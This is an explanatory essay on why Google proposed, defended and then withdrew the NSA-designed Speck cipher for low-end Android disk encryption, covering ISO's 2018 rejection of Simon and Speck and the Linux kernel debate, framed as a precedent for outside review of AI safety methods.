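# Public review as a condition for trusting AI safety methods: the precedent of Speck and Adiantum in Linux

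## Why did cheap Android phones need a new cipher in 2018?

Speck is a cipher, a procedure that scrambles data so that only someone with the secret key can read it. Researchers at the US National Security Agency (NSA) designed it and published it in 2013. In early 2018 Google added Speck to the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on Android phones, because it wanted to encrypt cheap phones that until then had stored their owners' data unencrypted. Other developers and cryptographers objected. Google dropped the plan within months, and its engineers designed a replacement called Adiantum. Much of the argument took place on public mailing lists, so anyone can still read who trusted which cipher and why. Companies that build the most capable AI models now face a related question of how much outside scrutiny their safety techniques should get before people rely on them. The 2018 debate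 was about phones, so the comparison with AI is an analogy drawn from outside it, and its value depends on what happened.

### Phones too slow for AES

Disk encryption protects the data on a lost or stolen phone. The phone keeps its storage scrambled and unscrambles each piece when an app needs it, so a thief who takes out the memory chip and reads it directly gets gibberish. Encryption doesn't protect the data from someone who picks up the phone while it is unlocked, or from a malicious app already running on it. Biggers (2017), in *fscrypt*, proposed a first version of Google's plan and described the main threat as a "single point-in-time permanent offline compromise", meaning that someone gets hold of the storage once and the owner never gets it back.

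The usual cipher for the job is the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES). Most new Android phones have processors with special instructions that make AES very fast. Manufacturers of the cheapest phones, and of some watches and televisions, save money by using older processor designs such as the ARM Cortex-A7, which lack those instructions and have to run AES with ordinary arithmetic. Biggers put typical speeds at 20 to 40 megabytes per second without the instructions and 300 to 800 with them. At 20 megabytes per second, an app that reads 100 megabytes when it opens makes its user wait five seconds for decryption alone. A shorter AES key helped by only about 30%.

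Google had required encryption on most Android devices since 2015, but it exempted those that ran AES at 50 mebibytes (about 52 megabytes) per second or less (Crowley and Biggers, *Introducing Adiantum*, 2019). Paul Crowley and Eric Biggers are the Google engineers who designed Adiantum, and Biggers also wrote the Speck code. Manufacturers of slow phones used this exemption to leave encryption off. Ted Ts'o, the kernel developer who accepted Speck into Linux's file encryption, put the phones' unsubsidized price at "well under $100", according to Phoronix's *EXT4/Fscrypt Changes For Linux 4.18*, so the people without encryption were mostly buyers in developing countries.

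### Blocks, streams and rounds

AES and Speck are block ciphers. A block cipher turns a fixed-size block of data (16 bytes for AES) into another block of the same size. A secret string of bits called the key, 256 bits long in the strongest version of AES, determines which output goes with which input. To encrypt anything longer than one block, software applies the cipher repeatedly according to a rule called a mode. The common mode for disks is XTS, which also mixes in each block's position so that identical blocks in different places encrypt differently.

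A stream cipher such as ChaCha20 works differently. It uses a key and a nonce (a number to use only once) to generate a long run of random-looking bits, called the keystream, without processing the message itself. The software then combines the keystream with the message using XOR, an operation that compares two bits and gives 0 if they match and 1 if they differ. Applying XOR with the same keystream again restores the message.

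Both kinds of cipher repeat, many times, a simple scrambling step that a processor can do quickly. Each repetition is called a round. A single round hides very little, and each additional round makes the cipher harder to break but slows the phone.

Cryptanalysts, who look for ways to break ciphers, usually attack versions with some of the rounds removed. The security margin is the share of the full cipher's rounds that the best known attack does not reach. According to Crowley and Biggers, the best attack on ChaCha has covered 7 rounds since 2008. The 20-round version therefore has a margin of 65% (13 of 20 rounds), and the faster 12-round version, ChaCha12, has a margin of about 42% (5 of 12). A cipher with a thin margin may be sound, but it has less room for future attacks to improve before they break it.

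Cryptographers use the word "attack" broadly. NSA's *Algorithms to Support the Evolution of Information Assurance Needs*, a question-and-answer document on Speck and its sister cipher Simon, uses it for any way of finding the key with less work than trying every key, even if the attacker needs every input and output of the cipher. Many published attacks would take longer than the age of the universe to carry out.

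AES, ChaCha and Speck are primitives, the basic building blocks of cryptography. Nobody has proved that any of them is secure. People trust a primitive because capable cryptanalysts have tried for years to break it and failed, so a new primitive has to go through the same scrutiny first. A construction, such as XTS or Adiantum, is a scheme built out of primitives. Its designers can often prove that anyone who could break the scheme could also break a primitive inside it. If the proof is correct, much of the confidence in an old primitive carries over to a new construction that uses it.

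### Why a fast stream cipher was not enough

On processors without AES instructions, ChaCha20 is several times faster than AES, and Google had chosen it for encrypted web traffic in 2014. A browser can attach a few extra bytes to an encrypted message without causing problems, including a tag that reveals tampering. Phone storage lacks room for those bytes, which made it difficult to use ChaCha20 the same way there.

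Storage has no room for extra bytes. It is divided into sectors, today usually of 4,096 bytes, and encrypting 4,096 bytes of data must produce exactly 4,096 bytes. If the result were even slightly longer, it would spill into a second sector. In a conference talk, *Adiantum*, Crowley and Biggers (2019) said that touching two sectors on every read or write halves speed, halves the lifetime of the storage, and makes it harder to guarantee that a write either finishes completely or does not happen at all. There is therefore nowhere to keep a fresh nonce for each write, so, as Crowley and Biggers (2018) write in *Adiantum*, the paper that sets out their design, "Nonce reuse is inevitable".

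For a stream cipher, reuse is ruinous. Suppose a phone stores the letter Y in some sector and later overwrites it with N. The key is the same and the nonce is the same, so the keystream is the same too:

| | First write | Second write |
|---|---|---|
| Message | 01011001 (Y) | 01001110 (N) |
| Keystream | 11000101 | 11000101 |
| Stored on the chip | 10011100 | 10001011 |

A thief who has both stored versions can XOR them together. The keystream cancels, leaving 00010111, which is Y XOR N. If the thief can guess that the first message was Y, then XORing the first stored version, 10011100, with Y, 01011001, gives the keystream, which decrypts the second message without the key. Guessing is often easy because real sectors hold thousands of bytes, many of them predictable (file headers, runs of zeros).

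In December 2017, Biggers proposed a patch, or change to the kernel code, that would encrypt file contents with ChaCha20, using each block's position in its file as the nonce. He warned about this weakness in the patch, but argued that the scheme would still protect against a one-time theft, because the thief would see only the latest version of each sector, and one version alone reveals nothing. Ard Biesheuvel, another kernel developer, replied that the scheme was "dubious" given so much nonce reuse.

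Two months later Google dropped the idea. Biggers (2018), in *[PATCH v2 0/5] crypto*, wrote that it would have been "much more insecure than we thought initially". Phones store data on flash memory, which wears out with use. To spread the wear, the flash hardware may write the new version of a sector to a different place while the old one is still on the chip. F2FS, a file system that some Android phones use, does not guarantee that data is overwritten in place either. One theft could therefore yield both versions, contrary to the assumption behind the ChaCha20 plan.

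A block cipher in XTS mode is much safer in the same situation. Someone who compares two versions of a sector can see which 16-byte blocks have changed, but learns little else about their contents. Google needed either a block cipher as fast as a stream cipher or a new way to use the stream cipher.

### How Speck works

Speck is a family of ten block ciphers with different block and key sizes. In the February 2018 patches, Biggers wrote that Google would "probably" offer Speck128/256, and it was the only variant in his file-encryption patch that May. Speck128/256 has a 128-bit block and a 256-bit key, the same sizes as the strongest version of AES.

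The cipher treats each block as two 64-bit words, here *x* and *y*. Beaulieu, Shors and colleagues (2013), the NSA team that designed Speck, define one round in five small steps:

1. Rotate *x* to the right by 8 bits, so that the bits that fall off one end reappear at the other.
2. Add *y* to *x*, discarding any overflow beyond 64 bits.
3. XOR a piece of the key into *x*.
4. Rotate *y* to the left by 3 bits.
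5. XOR the new *x* into *y*.

In symbols, with *k* for the piece of key, ⋙ and ⋘ for the rotations and ⊕ for XOR:

*x* ← ((*x* ⋙ 8) + *y* mod 2⁶⁴) ⊕ *k*

*y* ← (*y* ⋘ 3) ⊕ *x*

Speck128/256 repeats this 34 times, with a different piece of key each time. Software derives these pieces from the 256-bit key with the same round function, which keeps the program tiny. To decrypt, it runs the steps backwards and subtracts instead of adding. The rotations move each bit to new positions, and the carries in the addition prevent an analyst from describing the whole cipher with simple equations. Every processor can add, rotate and XOR quickly, which is the main reason Speck is fast. The cipher also uses no lookup tables, so its running time does not leak hints about the key, as the running time of AES software can.

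Speck's designers acknowledged that they had limited the number of rounds. They wrote that they had built in "a sufficient security margin, but not an excessive one", and that the margin was tighter than a more traditional design might have. Biggers (2018), in *[v2] fscrypt*, reported that, as of May 2018, the best known attack on Speck128/256 covered 25 of the 34 rounds, which left a margin of 9 rounds, or about 26%. The attack was not a practical threat, because it needed about 2²⁵³ steps, against an expected 2²⁵⁵ for trying keys one at a time, and 2¹²⁵ blocks of data chosen by the attacker, more than all the phones on Earth could store. Biggers considered the margin similar to that of AES. It was well below ChaCha20's 65%, but part of that gap came from designing Speck for speed, and Google would also have had to accept a smaller margin with ChaCha if it had needed the 12-round version.

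### What Google had to choose from

In December 2017 Biggers wrote that Google did not consider Speck "a viable alternative at this time". He knew of no block cipher that matched ChaCha20 in speed, security margin and public analysis together. By February the proposal was Speck. The facts about Speck had hardly changed in those two months, but ChaCha20 had been ruled out.

Older block ciphers such as Twofish, Serpent and Camellia were too slow. Others, such as PRESENT, suited special-purpose chips and ran even more slowly than AES in software. By May Biggers had also rejected nine more candidates, each for being too slow, too little studied or not strong enough. Crowley and Biggers later published timings for several options on a Cortex-A7 running at 1.19 gigahertz, with 4,096-byte sectors. Dividing the clock speed by their figures gives rough speeds in megabytes per second:

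| Cipher | Processor cycles per byte | Megabytes per second |
|---|---|---|
| AES-256 in XTS mode (decryption) | 58.6 | 20 |
| XTEA in XTS mode | 28.7 | 41 |
| NOEKEON in XTS mode | 26.9 | 44 |
| Speck128/256 in XTS mode | 15.8 | 75 |
| ChaCha20 alone | 11.2 | 106 |
| ChaCha12 alone | 7.1 | 168 |

The older block ciphers XTEA and NOEKEON are slower than the 50 mebibytes per second that Google had used as its cut-off for AES, while Speck is well above it.

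On 24 April 2018 Jason Donenfeld, a kernel developer with doubts about Speck's design, asked Google to replace it with "something more cryptographically justifiable". In reply, Biggers (2018), in *[PATCH v2 0/5] crypto*, set out the main alternatives Google had considered. It could use ChaCha20 and accept the reused nonces. It could use its own new construction, which combined ChaCha with a fast hash function called Poly1305 to encrypt a whole sector as one unit. Or it could leave the phones with no encryption. He added that it might be possible to change the F2FS file system to make room for nonces, but this would take extensive work and would not help phones that used other storage software.

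Biggers relied heavily on the comparison with no encryption, which was what owners of these phones already had. This is a strong argument for encrypting the phones but a weaker one for Speck in particular, because almost any cipher is better than none, and the same reasoning had been used to support ChaCha20 in December.

The main alternative to Speck was the new construction. In February Biggers had called it "theoretically attractive" but more complicated than Speck and harder to implement efficiently. In April it was still unpublished, and nobody outside Google had analysed it. In May he wrote that cryptographers needed more time to review and accept constructions of this sort. Google published a faster design based on it, called Adiantum, that same year.

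## Why did the international standards body reject Speck?

When Google proposed Speck for Linux in February 2018, NSA had already spent more than three years trying to get the cipher into an international standard. The standard, ISO/IEC 29192-2, lists approved block ciphers for small devices. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish it jointly, and a group of cryptography experts called Working Group 2 maintains it. In April 2018, the group cancelled the project to add Speck and its sister cipher, Simon.

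Most of what outsiders know about the process comes from Tomer Ashur and Atul Luykx, cryptographers at KU Leuven in Belgium who took part in the working group as experts and opposed the ciphers. The vote counts and written replies in their paper, *An Account of the ISO/IEC Standardization of Simon and Speck*, come from committee documents. They reconstructed some of the conversations at the meetings from memory, and those deserve more caution.

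### How a cipher gets into an ISO standard

The members of the joint committee are countries, each acting through a national standards body. Experts from these bodies meet every six months. A proposal begins with a study period, in which the experts say whether the standard needs the new cipher. They then revise a working draft until they think the national bodies can vote on it. An editor runs the project, answers comments and prepares each new draft. The editors for Simon and Speck were Doug Shors and Louis Wingers, NSA employees and two of the ciphers' six designers.

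A draft passes the voting stage if it has consensus, which ISO defines as general agreement without "sustained opposition to substantial issues" from any important party. Unanimity isn't necessary. When consensus is unclear, a two-thirds majority may be enough, and the working group used 66% as its threshold.

These rules favour a proposal that is already under way. Many national bodies have nobody who can evaluate a cipher, so they abstain or approve by default. Ashur and Luykx say that opponents had to approach countries one at a time and ask whether they were really content with Simon and Speck. They also complain that the burden of proof fell on opponents, which they consider a poor way to set security standards.

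NSA had practical reasons to seek ISO approval. It wanted the Department of Defense to be able to buy secure equipment commercially, and manufacturers build to standards. ISO approval would also make it harder for a country to justify keeping out products that contained the cipher, because World Trade Organization agreements urge regulators to follow international standards. John Kelsey, a cryptographer at the US standards agency NIST, said in 2015 that NIST would encourage NSA to take designs such as Simon and Speck to conferences and standards organizations. So NSA was doing roughly what people who wanted outside scrutiny of its work had asked for.

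### From Mexico City to Wuhan

At a meeting in Mexico City in October 2014, NSA proposed including Simon and Speck in the standard. Four national bodies answered the first call for comments. The United States and Russia supported the ciphers, and Germany and Norway objected. At the next meeting, in Kuching, Malaysia, in April 2015, the group extended the study period by six months but allowed a preliminary draft to circulate at the same time. The new call for comments left out the question of whether the standard should include the ciphers, which the editors later treated as settled.

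About half the experts who replied said they did not yet understand the ciphers' security well enough, and several asked for a design rationale, an account of the reasons for each choice and the attacks the designers tried. In Jaipur, India, in October 2015, Wingers answered that supplying one was not the designers' job. He added that the cryptanalysis had stabilized and that he expected no new results. According to the two critics, NSA repeated this claim at every meeting, and each time new results appeared before the next meeting.

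The experts' comments on the first full draft showed widespread distrust. The editors replied that the decision to start the amendment "has already been made". In an informal poll in Tampa, Florida, in April 2016, sixteen experts wanted a second working draft, eight wanted to go straight to a ballot and eight abstained. The second draft included a request for comments on block size and new attacks but did not address the wider distrust, so most of the comments that came back were about block size.

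The small block sizes were a real technical problem. A block cipher with *n*-bit blocks starts to leak information after encrypting about 2^(*n*/2) blocks under one key, because two outputs are then likely to match. The limit is about 100 megabytes for a 48-bit block and 34 gigabytes for a 64-bit block, and no improvement to the cipher's inner workings can remove it. The editors defended the 48-bit versions in April 2016, dropped them in October, and dropped everything below 128 bits in April 2017. The critics point out that NSA had mostly used the small versions to advertise the ciphers' efficiency. The large versions compared less well with the alternatives.

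The national bodies voted on three successive drafts. The shares below leave out abstentions.

| Vote | For | Against | Share for |
|---|---|---|---|
| First draft, discussed in Hamilton, New Zealand, April 2017 | 15 | 8 | 65.2% |
| Second draft, discussed in Berlin, October 2017 | 15 | 7 | 68.2% |
| Third draft, discussed in Wuhan, China, April 2018 | 14 | 8 | 63.6% |
| Motion to cancel the project, Wuhan | 8 | 4 | 66.7% |

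The first draft fell less than one percentage point short of the required two-thirds majority, and 26 bodies abstained. The second draft reached it, but a two-thirds majority only allows the working group to presume consensus. Because objections were still unresolved, the group sent out a third draft instead of advancing the project. On the third ballot, one country changing its vote from no to yes would have restored the Berlin result.

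At the Wuhan meeting, the editors took part by Skype and asked for a fourth draft. Some experts replied that another draft was pointless if NSA would give no more information. Of the sixteen countries present, eight voted to cancel the project, four voted to continue, and four abstained. The parent committee later ratified the cancellation.

NSA's *SIMON and SPECK Information Paper* describes the same ballots more favourably. It reports "a solid majority" of participating national bodies in favour at each stage, which is correct if abstentions don't count. On the first ballot, the 15 supporters were only 31% of the 49 bodies that replied. The paper also says the proposal needed an "effective 75%" in favour, without explaining how that figure relates to the two-thirds rule. All three drafts fell short of 75%, but one reached two-thirds and NSA still could not proceed.

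### What the designers left out

A design rationale shows cryptanalysts which attacks the designer has already ruled out, so they don't have to repeat that work. It also records how far the designer expects attacks to get. If the designer expected attacks to reach 20 rounds and someone later reaches 24, the gap suggests the designer missed something. Without that prediction, outsiders can't tell whether a new attack should worry them.

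NSA's 2013 paper introducing the ciphers contained no security analysis of this kind. Whether NSA left the gap open for four years is disputed. According to its abstract, *SIMON and SPECK* (Beaulieu, Shors and colleagues, 2015) summarizes the design rationale, and NSA later directed people to it for "some of the design rationale". ISO experts did not consider this sufficient. Many of the comments on the first ballot mentioned the missing rationale, and the editors then promised a document about both the design and the team's security analysis.

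*Notes on the design and analysis of SIMON and SPECK* (Beaulieu, Shors and colleagues, 2017) fulfilled that promise in June, at least formally. The designers wrote that they had used standard methods to search for the best differential and linear attacks, the two kinds that had gone furthest against the ciphers, and that they agreed with outside researchers' results. They gave the number of rounds at which the strongest patterns became undetectable, and said they had chosen the total number of rounds to give a security margin similar to that of AES-128.

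The critics mainly objected that almost none of this was new. The designers did not release their search tools or explain in detail how they had reached their limits, and they mostly cited academic papers. They also gave no rule for the number of rounds. In Simon, for example, lengthening the key from three words to four adds no rounds at the 48-bit block size, two rounds at 64 bits and three at 128 bits. The designers did not explain this pattern, though there may be a good reason for it.

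Ashur also objected to a passage that cited his own work. The designers wrote in the notes that counters built into both ciphers block rotational attacks, which exploit the way a cipher treats rotated versions of the same data, and they cited a paper by Ashur and Yunwen Liu. That paper presented a way to find rotational patterns even when a cipher uses constants such as these counters, with Speck as its example. For some versions of Speck, a follow-up used the method to find patterns that covered more rounds than any differential or linear pattern. This suggests that the designers' summary of outside research, which made up most of their case, was unreliable on this point, though it does not mean that the full cipher was weak.

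### How many rounds were left?

The most detailed argument concerned the security margin. The designers claimed that after four years of outside analysis, Speck's versions still had a margin "averaging around 30%", and more than 25% in every case. They added that their own analysis when choosing the number of rounds had been consistent with these figures. ISO experts tried to check this by combining numbers scattered through the notes.

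The calculation starts from differential cryptanalysis, in which an attacker encrypts pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way and looks for a particular difference in the outputs. A path is one route the difference can take through the rounds. Each round makes the path less likely, until it is too rare to detect even with every possible input. By the designers' figures, this happens at 10 rounds for Speck32/64, the smallest version, and at 21 rounds for the versions with a 128-bit block.

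A real attack can go further. Several paths can begin and end with the same differences, which makes them easier to detect together than any one alone. The designers allowed "an additional round or two" for this in Speck. Attackers can usually add a round at each end. The cryptanalyst Itai Dinur had also shown that an attack can cover more rounds than the pattern it uses. The number of extra rounds is at least the number of words in the key, which is four for both versions in the table below. Adding these allowances reproduces the critics' published figure of 18.2% for Speck32/64. The second column shows the same calculation for Speck128/256, the version Google wanted.

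| | Speck32/64 | Speck128/256 |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds at which the best single path becomes undetectable | 10 | 21 |
| Allowance for several paths together | 2 | 2 |
| One extra round at each end | 2 | 2 |
| Rounds added by Dinur's method | 4 | 4 |
| Rounds an attack might reach | 18 | 29 |
| Rounds in the full cipher | 22 | 34 |
| Rounds left | 4 | 5 |
| Margin | 18.2% | 14.7% |

The critics said that 18.2% was the largest margin of any Speck version by this method, and they considered the method generous to NSA because it relied on the assumption that nobody would find a longer path. But no one had carried out an attack that combined all these allowances. The best published attack on Speck128/256 reached 25 rounds in 2018, which left a margin of 26%, just above the designers' minimum. The designers described what attackers had achieved so far, while the critics estimated what attackers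 might achieve with techniques the designers acknowledged. Neither figure shows that Speck is breakable in practice. The dispute mattered because outsiders could not check the claim about NSA's own analysis in 2013 without material that NSA had not released.

The decisive problem for Simon was the designers' unexplained estimate that, in the worst case, the combined effect of many paths might increase the number of detectable rounds by 50%. With that allowance and an extra round at each end, an attack on Simon128/128 might reach 57.5 of its 68 rounds, leaving a margin of 15%. After the experts objected, the designers revised the notes in February 2018. They changed the estimate to 25%, apologized for the lack of clarity, and explained that 50% had been a very conservative upper bound. With the 25% estimate, the same calculation gives 48.25 rounds and a margin of 29%.

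The revision may have been a fair correction, and the designers supported it with published research as well as their internal analysis. But the critics had a private message in which the design team said that a pattern detectable at 18 rounds probably existed. That matches the 50% estimate for the smallest version of Simon, whose single paths become undetectable at 12 rounds. Outsiders couldn't tell which estimate to use, and the choice roughly doubled the margin.

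### Two questions about secret knowledge

At the Berlin meeting in October 2017, experts asked the editors whether NSA, when it published the ciphers in 2013, already knew of all the attacks that academics later found. They also asked whether NSA now knew of any others. The editors declined to answer either question.

A yes to the first question would have been mildly reassuring, because it would have meant that the designers had allowed for those attacks when they chose the number of rounds, while a no would have meant that outsiders had found attacks the designers missed. The second question was more serious, because if NSA had unpublished attacks that went further than the public ones, the real margin was smaller than anyone else could calculate. An intelligence agency has a reason to avoid such questions whatever the answers are, since its replies could reveal how good its codebreakers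 are. Ashur and Luykx quote the explanation that NSA "can't release internal analysis". The need for secrecy makes the refusal easier to understand, but experts still had to vote without the information.

NSA later stated in its information paper that it was "not aware of any cryptanalytic technique" that would let it or anyone else exploit Simon or Speck. *Presentations and Papers*, NSA's list of its publications on the ciphers, dates the statement to 15 August 2018. This was ten months after Berlin and four months after the project had ended, so the statement could not have affected the vote.

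The attestation also covers less than the questions asked in Berlin. NSA could have signed it truthfully while knowing of an unpublished attack on, say, 28 rounds of Speck128/256, if that attack would take impossibly long to carry out and so could not be exploited. The statement also did not cover what NSA had known in 2013. Still, NSA plainly denied having a practical way to read users' data, which is what users would care about most. Being caught in a false denial would damage NSA badly, but outsiders have no way to verify the statement.

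### NSA's case for its ciphers

NSA argued that it had been unusually open. Its research division began designing Simon and Speck in 2011 because the government might need encryption for very small devices. It published both ciphers in full in 2013, with no patents or licence restrictions. NSA called this view of its design work "almost unprecedented". It said that experts come to agree on a cipher's security by studying it thoroughly, and that Simon and Speck had attracted such study because they were so simple. It counted more than 50 papers and theses on them by August 2016, and more than 70 papers by August 2018. None had broken either cipher, which NSA took as support for its own conclusion that they were secure.

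Ashur and Luykx gave reasons to discount the number of papers. Any attack on a new cipher counts as a new result, even if it is on a version with a third of the rounds removed, so a prominent and simple design will attract many papers. Academics also understood ciphers built from addition, rotation and XOR less well than other kinds, and hardly anyone had analysed how Simon and Speck derive the key for each round. These are fair limits on what 70 papers can show. They concern the quality and coverage of outside review, and don't support the idea that Speck had escaped it.

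NSA's other argument was that it trusted the ciphers itself. It had certified the largest versions of Simon and Speck as strong enough for National Security Systems, the networks that carry classified and other sensitive government information, and had paid for prototypes. Planting a weakness in them would have put the government's own secrets at risk. This is weaker evidence of trust than it sounds, because NSA planned only limited use of the ciphers. As of 2016, it had not added either to its main list of approved commercial algorithms, and it advised anyone choosing between them and AES that "If AES-256 can be implemented, it should be."

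Bruce Schneier, an American cryptographer and security writer, also doubted that the ciphers had backdoors, meaning weaknesses put in deliberately and hidden from users (*Two NSA Algorithms Rejected by the ISO*, 2018). Speck's design is another reason for doubt, because it repeats a few simple operations and leaves few places to hide anything. The critics' talk includes the retort "Where are we going to install a backdoor, in the AND or the XOR?" The critics also note that a true backdoor in a block cipher, one that only its designer could use, would amount to a form of public-key encryption, which is much harder to disguise as something this small. None of this rules out the simpler possibility that NSA had found an ordinary weakness before anyone else and kept quiet about it.

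### Three complaints that people often merge

Some of the opposition arose because NSA had designed the ciphers. It began on the day of the proposal, when dj (2014) reported the news from Mexico City in *Simon, Speck and ISO*, a message to a cryptography mailing list, and judged that the ciphers "look OK" but that their source was "not a little bit tainted". Documents leaked by the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden had shown that the agency sought to weaken commercial encryption, and many cryptographers believed it had already done so in a standard called Dual EC. Schneier's *ISO Rejects NSA Encryption Algorithms* quotes a Reuters report that more than a dozen of the experts involved feared NSA might be able to crack Simon and Speck. Orr Dunkelman, an Israeli delegate, said, "I don't trust the designers". The critics recall that in Jaipur the head of the US delegation, Debby Wallner, called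 Dual EC the elephant in the room and said that NSA had apologized and that it was time to move on.

The missing explanations are a separate complaint from distrust of NSA, and would apply to any designer. *The NSA still gets their way when it comes to cryptographic standards*, a commentary from the Berlin business school ESMT, distinguishes the two complaints and calls it "mandatory best practice" to publish a security analysis with a new cipher. NSA's role did make the missing explanations more worrying, because the agency probably knows more about breaking ciphers than academics do and so could be concealing more. But a better document could have answered this complaint, though not the objection to NSA as the designer.

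Another reason was the designers' behavior, which Ashur and Luykx (2018), in *How we avoided a second Dual EC DRBG fiasco*, called "very strange and aggressive". Their examples include designers acting as editors and ruling on objections to their own work, a request for a country-level vote that ISO's rules did not provide for, and an editor's remark that any native English speaker would have understood the notes. They say the editors refused when experts whose first language was not English asked for an explanation. This is one side's version, and NSA has not responded to it in its published papers. The best-supported part is the critics' description of the editors' written replies, because it quotes them. In Berlin, the editors' standard answer to countries that asked for more was that they would provide no further design rationale.

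The official reasons for cancelling the project mostly concerned the lack of explanation for the ciphers' design. The working group wrote that the ciphers were "not properly motivated and their security properties are not sufficiently understood", and that the designers had refused requests for more information about the design. It also mentioned the dispute's effect on cooperation within ISO and on ISO's reputation. It said the decision was "not a statement about the security or the quality of the algorithms" and passed no judgement on what the designers and editors had done. It did not mention the NSA's history.

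Such a text has to be acceptable to many countries, so its omission of NSA's past doesn't prove that the past was unimportant. Biggers, at Google, thought the rejection was primarily political. The critics insisted that it was not about politics, but they also argued in their slides that there was so much doubt about the ciphers that approving them would harm ISO, whether or not they were secure. Distrust of NSA made people ask harder questions, and NSA's refusals to answer then gave them a reason to vote no that did not depend on distrust.

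Another part of ISO reached the opposite decision. NSA's *SIMON and SPECK New Publication Update* reports that in November 2018, seven months after the Wuhan meeting, ISO published two standards for using Simon and Speck in radio-frequency identification tags, the small wireless chips that track goods and open doors. The subcommittee for automatic identification and data capture is responsible for the Simon standard, and ISO/IEC confirmed it again in April 2024.

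## Why did Google withdraw Speck from Android and Linux?

Linux developers learned of the ISO vote on 24 April 2018, when Google's Speck code was already part of the unfinished Linux 4.17. Google's engineers defended the cipher through the spring and extended it to file encryption. In August they gave it up and refused to let Android phones use it, and the kernel's developers deleted the code soon afterwards. The people involved explained these two decisions in different ways. Because they argued on public mailing lists, outsiders can compare most of the explanations with what people did at the time.

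### From first patch to deletion

| Date in 2018 | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 February | Biggers posts the first Speck patches |
| 24 April | Donenfeld objects and sends a patch to delete the code, which the maintainers reject |
| 7 May | Biggers posts a patch that lets Linux's file encryption use Speck |
| 1 June | Ashur writes to the mailing lists |
| 3 June | Linux 4.17 comes out with Speck in it |
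| 5 June | Ts'o submits the file-encryption change for Linux 4.18 |
| 1 August | A Google engineer writes a change removing Speck from Android's own code |
| 6 August | Biggers announces that Android will not use Speck, and Donenfeld proposes deletion again |
| 12 August | Linux 4.18 comes out with Speck as an option for file encryption |
| 23 December | Linux 4.20 comes out without Speck |

The first replies were friendly. Jeffrey Walton, a programmer who had written a version of Speck for the Crypto++ software library, answered the February patches with "+1 on SPECK". The main difficulty was practical. Biggers (2018) pointed out in *crypto: Speck support* that NSA's paper did not give the order in which software should store the bytes of a block, so two programs that chose differently could not read each other's data. He wrote to the designers and revised his test data to match their answer.

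Biggers said from the start that Speck was "somewhat controversial due to its origin". In the help text for the kernel's configuration menu, he warned that Speck might not be as secure as AES and advised anyone unsure to leave it out.

On 24 April, Donenfeld wrote, "Can we please not Speck?" and linked to Ashur's announcement of the ISO result. Seven minutes later he sent a patch to delete the code, *crypto: remove Speck* (Donenfeld, 2018). He explained that "This NSA-designed cipher was rejected for inclusion in international standards" and said he wanted it gone before anyone started using it by accident. The maintainers rejected the patch, and two weeks later they accepted a proposal by Biggers (2018) to use Speck for file encryption.

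Google's reversal first appeared in Android's code on 1 August, when Kaiser (2018) wrote in *Revert "Support Speck encryption"* that Google had decided not to allow Speck in Android P (released as Android 9) and that nobody had used the code outside testing. The public announcement followed on 6 August in *crypto: HPolyC support* (Biggers, 2018), which introduced HPolyC, the replacement from which Adiantum developed. Biggers sent copies to Donenfeld, Ashur and Samuel Neves, a cryptographer who had also criticized the plan. Donenfeld posted his second deletion patch about half an hour later.

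Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains older supported versions of Linux, removed Speck from at least one of versions 4.18 and 4.19, although Tom's Hardware's *NSA-Designed Speck Algorithm to Be Removed From Linux 4.20* reported that it would remain in 4.17, 4.18 and 4.19. Donenfeld's final deletion patch included a request to apply it to older supported versions as well. The copy that Kroah-Hartman committed deletes instructions for Speck file encryption that first appeared in 4.18, so it must belong to the 4.18 or 4.19 series.

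### "Speck is replacing no encryption"

Biggers's main argument in April was that critics should compare Speck with no encryption, because the phones in question stored their data unencrypted. He told Donenfeld, "By removing Speck, you are removing encryption." He found it unfortunate that people who argued keenly about the choice of cipher said so little about unencrypted phones.

Neves replied that people had often used "better than nothing" to defend bad choices that then kept better ones out. His example was RC4, an old stream cipher that stayed in wide use long after cryptographers had found serious weaknesses in it. Ashur wrote on 1 June that if a cipher comes with Android, users will assume that Google and Linux consider it good and won't know it was accepted only because the alternative was nothing. He expected phones too slow for AES to disappear within two to five years and saw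 no emergency that justified using a doubtful cipher in the meantime. He concluded that "as a first step, no-encryption is better than using Speck".

Ashur's argument is hard to accept in the case of a stolen phone. Even if NSA had a secret way to break Speck, an ordinary thief would not have it, and Speck would still keep the thief from reading the owner's messages and photographs. The argument is stronger as a claim about what Google would do next. A company that has shipped an adequate cipher has less reason to work on a good one, and a cipher in millions of phones is difficult to replace.

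Later events give this claim some support. On 7 May, Biggers wrote that Google hoped to offer HPolyC "eventually" but that he had not yet had a chance to program it. He didn't want to leave users unprotected while Google spent a long time looking for the perfect algorithm. Three months later, Google had dropped Speck, and he posted working code for HPolyC. Losing Speck may have sped up the work, although Google's engineers had designed HPolyC before the April dispute and meant to use it anyway. The delay also meant that buyers of the cheapest phones had to wait longer for any encryption.

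### The alternatives Neves proposed

In his first message, on 25 April, Neves set aside who had designed Speck and wrote that Google's case for it had gaps even if it were an ideal cipher. Google had said in the patch that only a modern cipher built from addition, rotation and XOR would be fast enough, but had listed Threefish, which is such a cipher, among the designs that were too slow. Neves asked why, and suggested several other ciphers that Google might have overlooked.

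Neves thought the biggest problem was that the patch also added a version of Speck with 64-bit blocks, in the XTS mode used for disks, even though Google said it wanted 128-bit blocks. As in the ISO dispute, the concern was that a disk can easily hold more data than a cipher with such small blocks can safely encrypt. He could find no other 64-bit cipher in XTS mode in the kernel, and he feared that someone would later misuse this one.

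Biggers agreed that his explanation should have been better and that he should have considered more ciphers. A fair comparison required a version of each cipher tuned to the phones' processors, which could take him more than a week to write. He had tested Threefish only in an untuned version, which ran at less than a quarter of Speck's speed. He replied that some devices might need the extra speed of Speck's 64-bit version, but he was willing to drop it if none did. His file-encryption patch in May offered only the 128-bit version, though the 64-bit code stayed in the kernel until Speck was deleted.

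Biggers then wrote tuned versions of all but one of the block ciphers Neves had suggested, and of some that others had proposed. Google needed at least 50 megabytes per second and preferably more. The table gives the decryption speeds he reported on 7 May for the main candidates, with his reason for rejecting each.

| Cipher | Megabytes per second | Biggers's objection |
|---|---|---|
| ChaCha12 in MEM mode | 135 | New construction with doubtful security |
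| Chaskey-LTS | 99 | Only 64-bit security |
| RC5, 12 rounds | 70 | Known attack |
| Speck128/256 | 70 | None (his choice) |
| LEA, 128-bit key | 68 | Less studied, and harder to program well |
| LEA, 256-bit key | 50 | Too slow |
| Threefish-256 | 48 | Too slow |
| RC6 | 47 | Too slow |
| RC5, 20 rounds | 44 | Too slow |
| SPARX-128/128 | 39 | Too slow |

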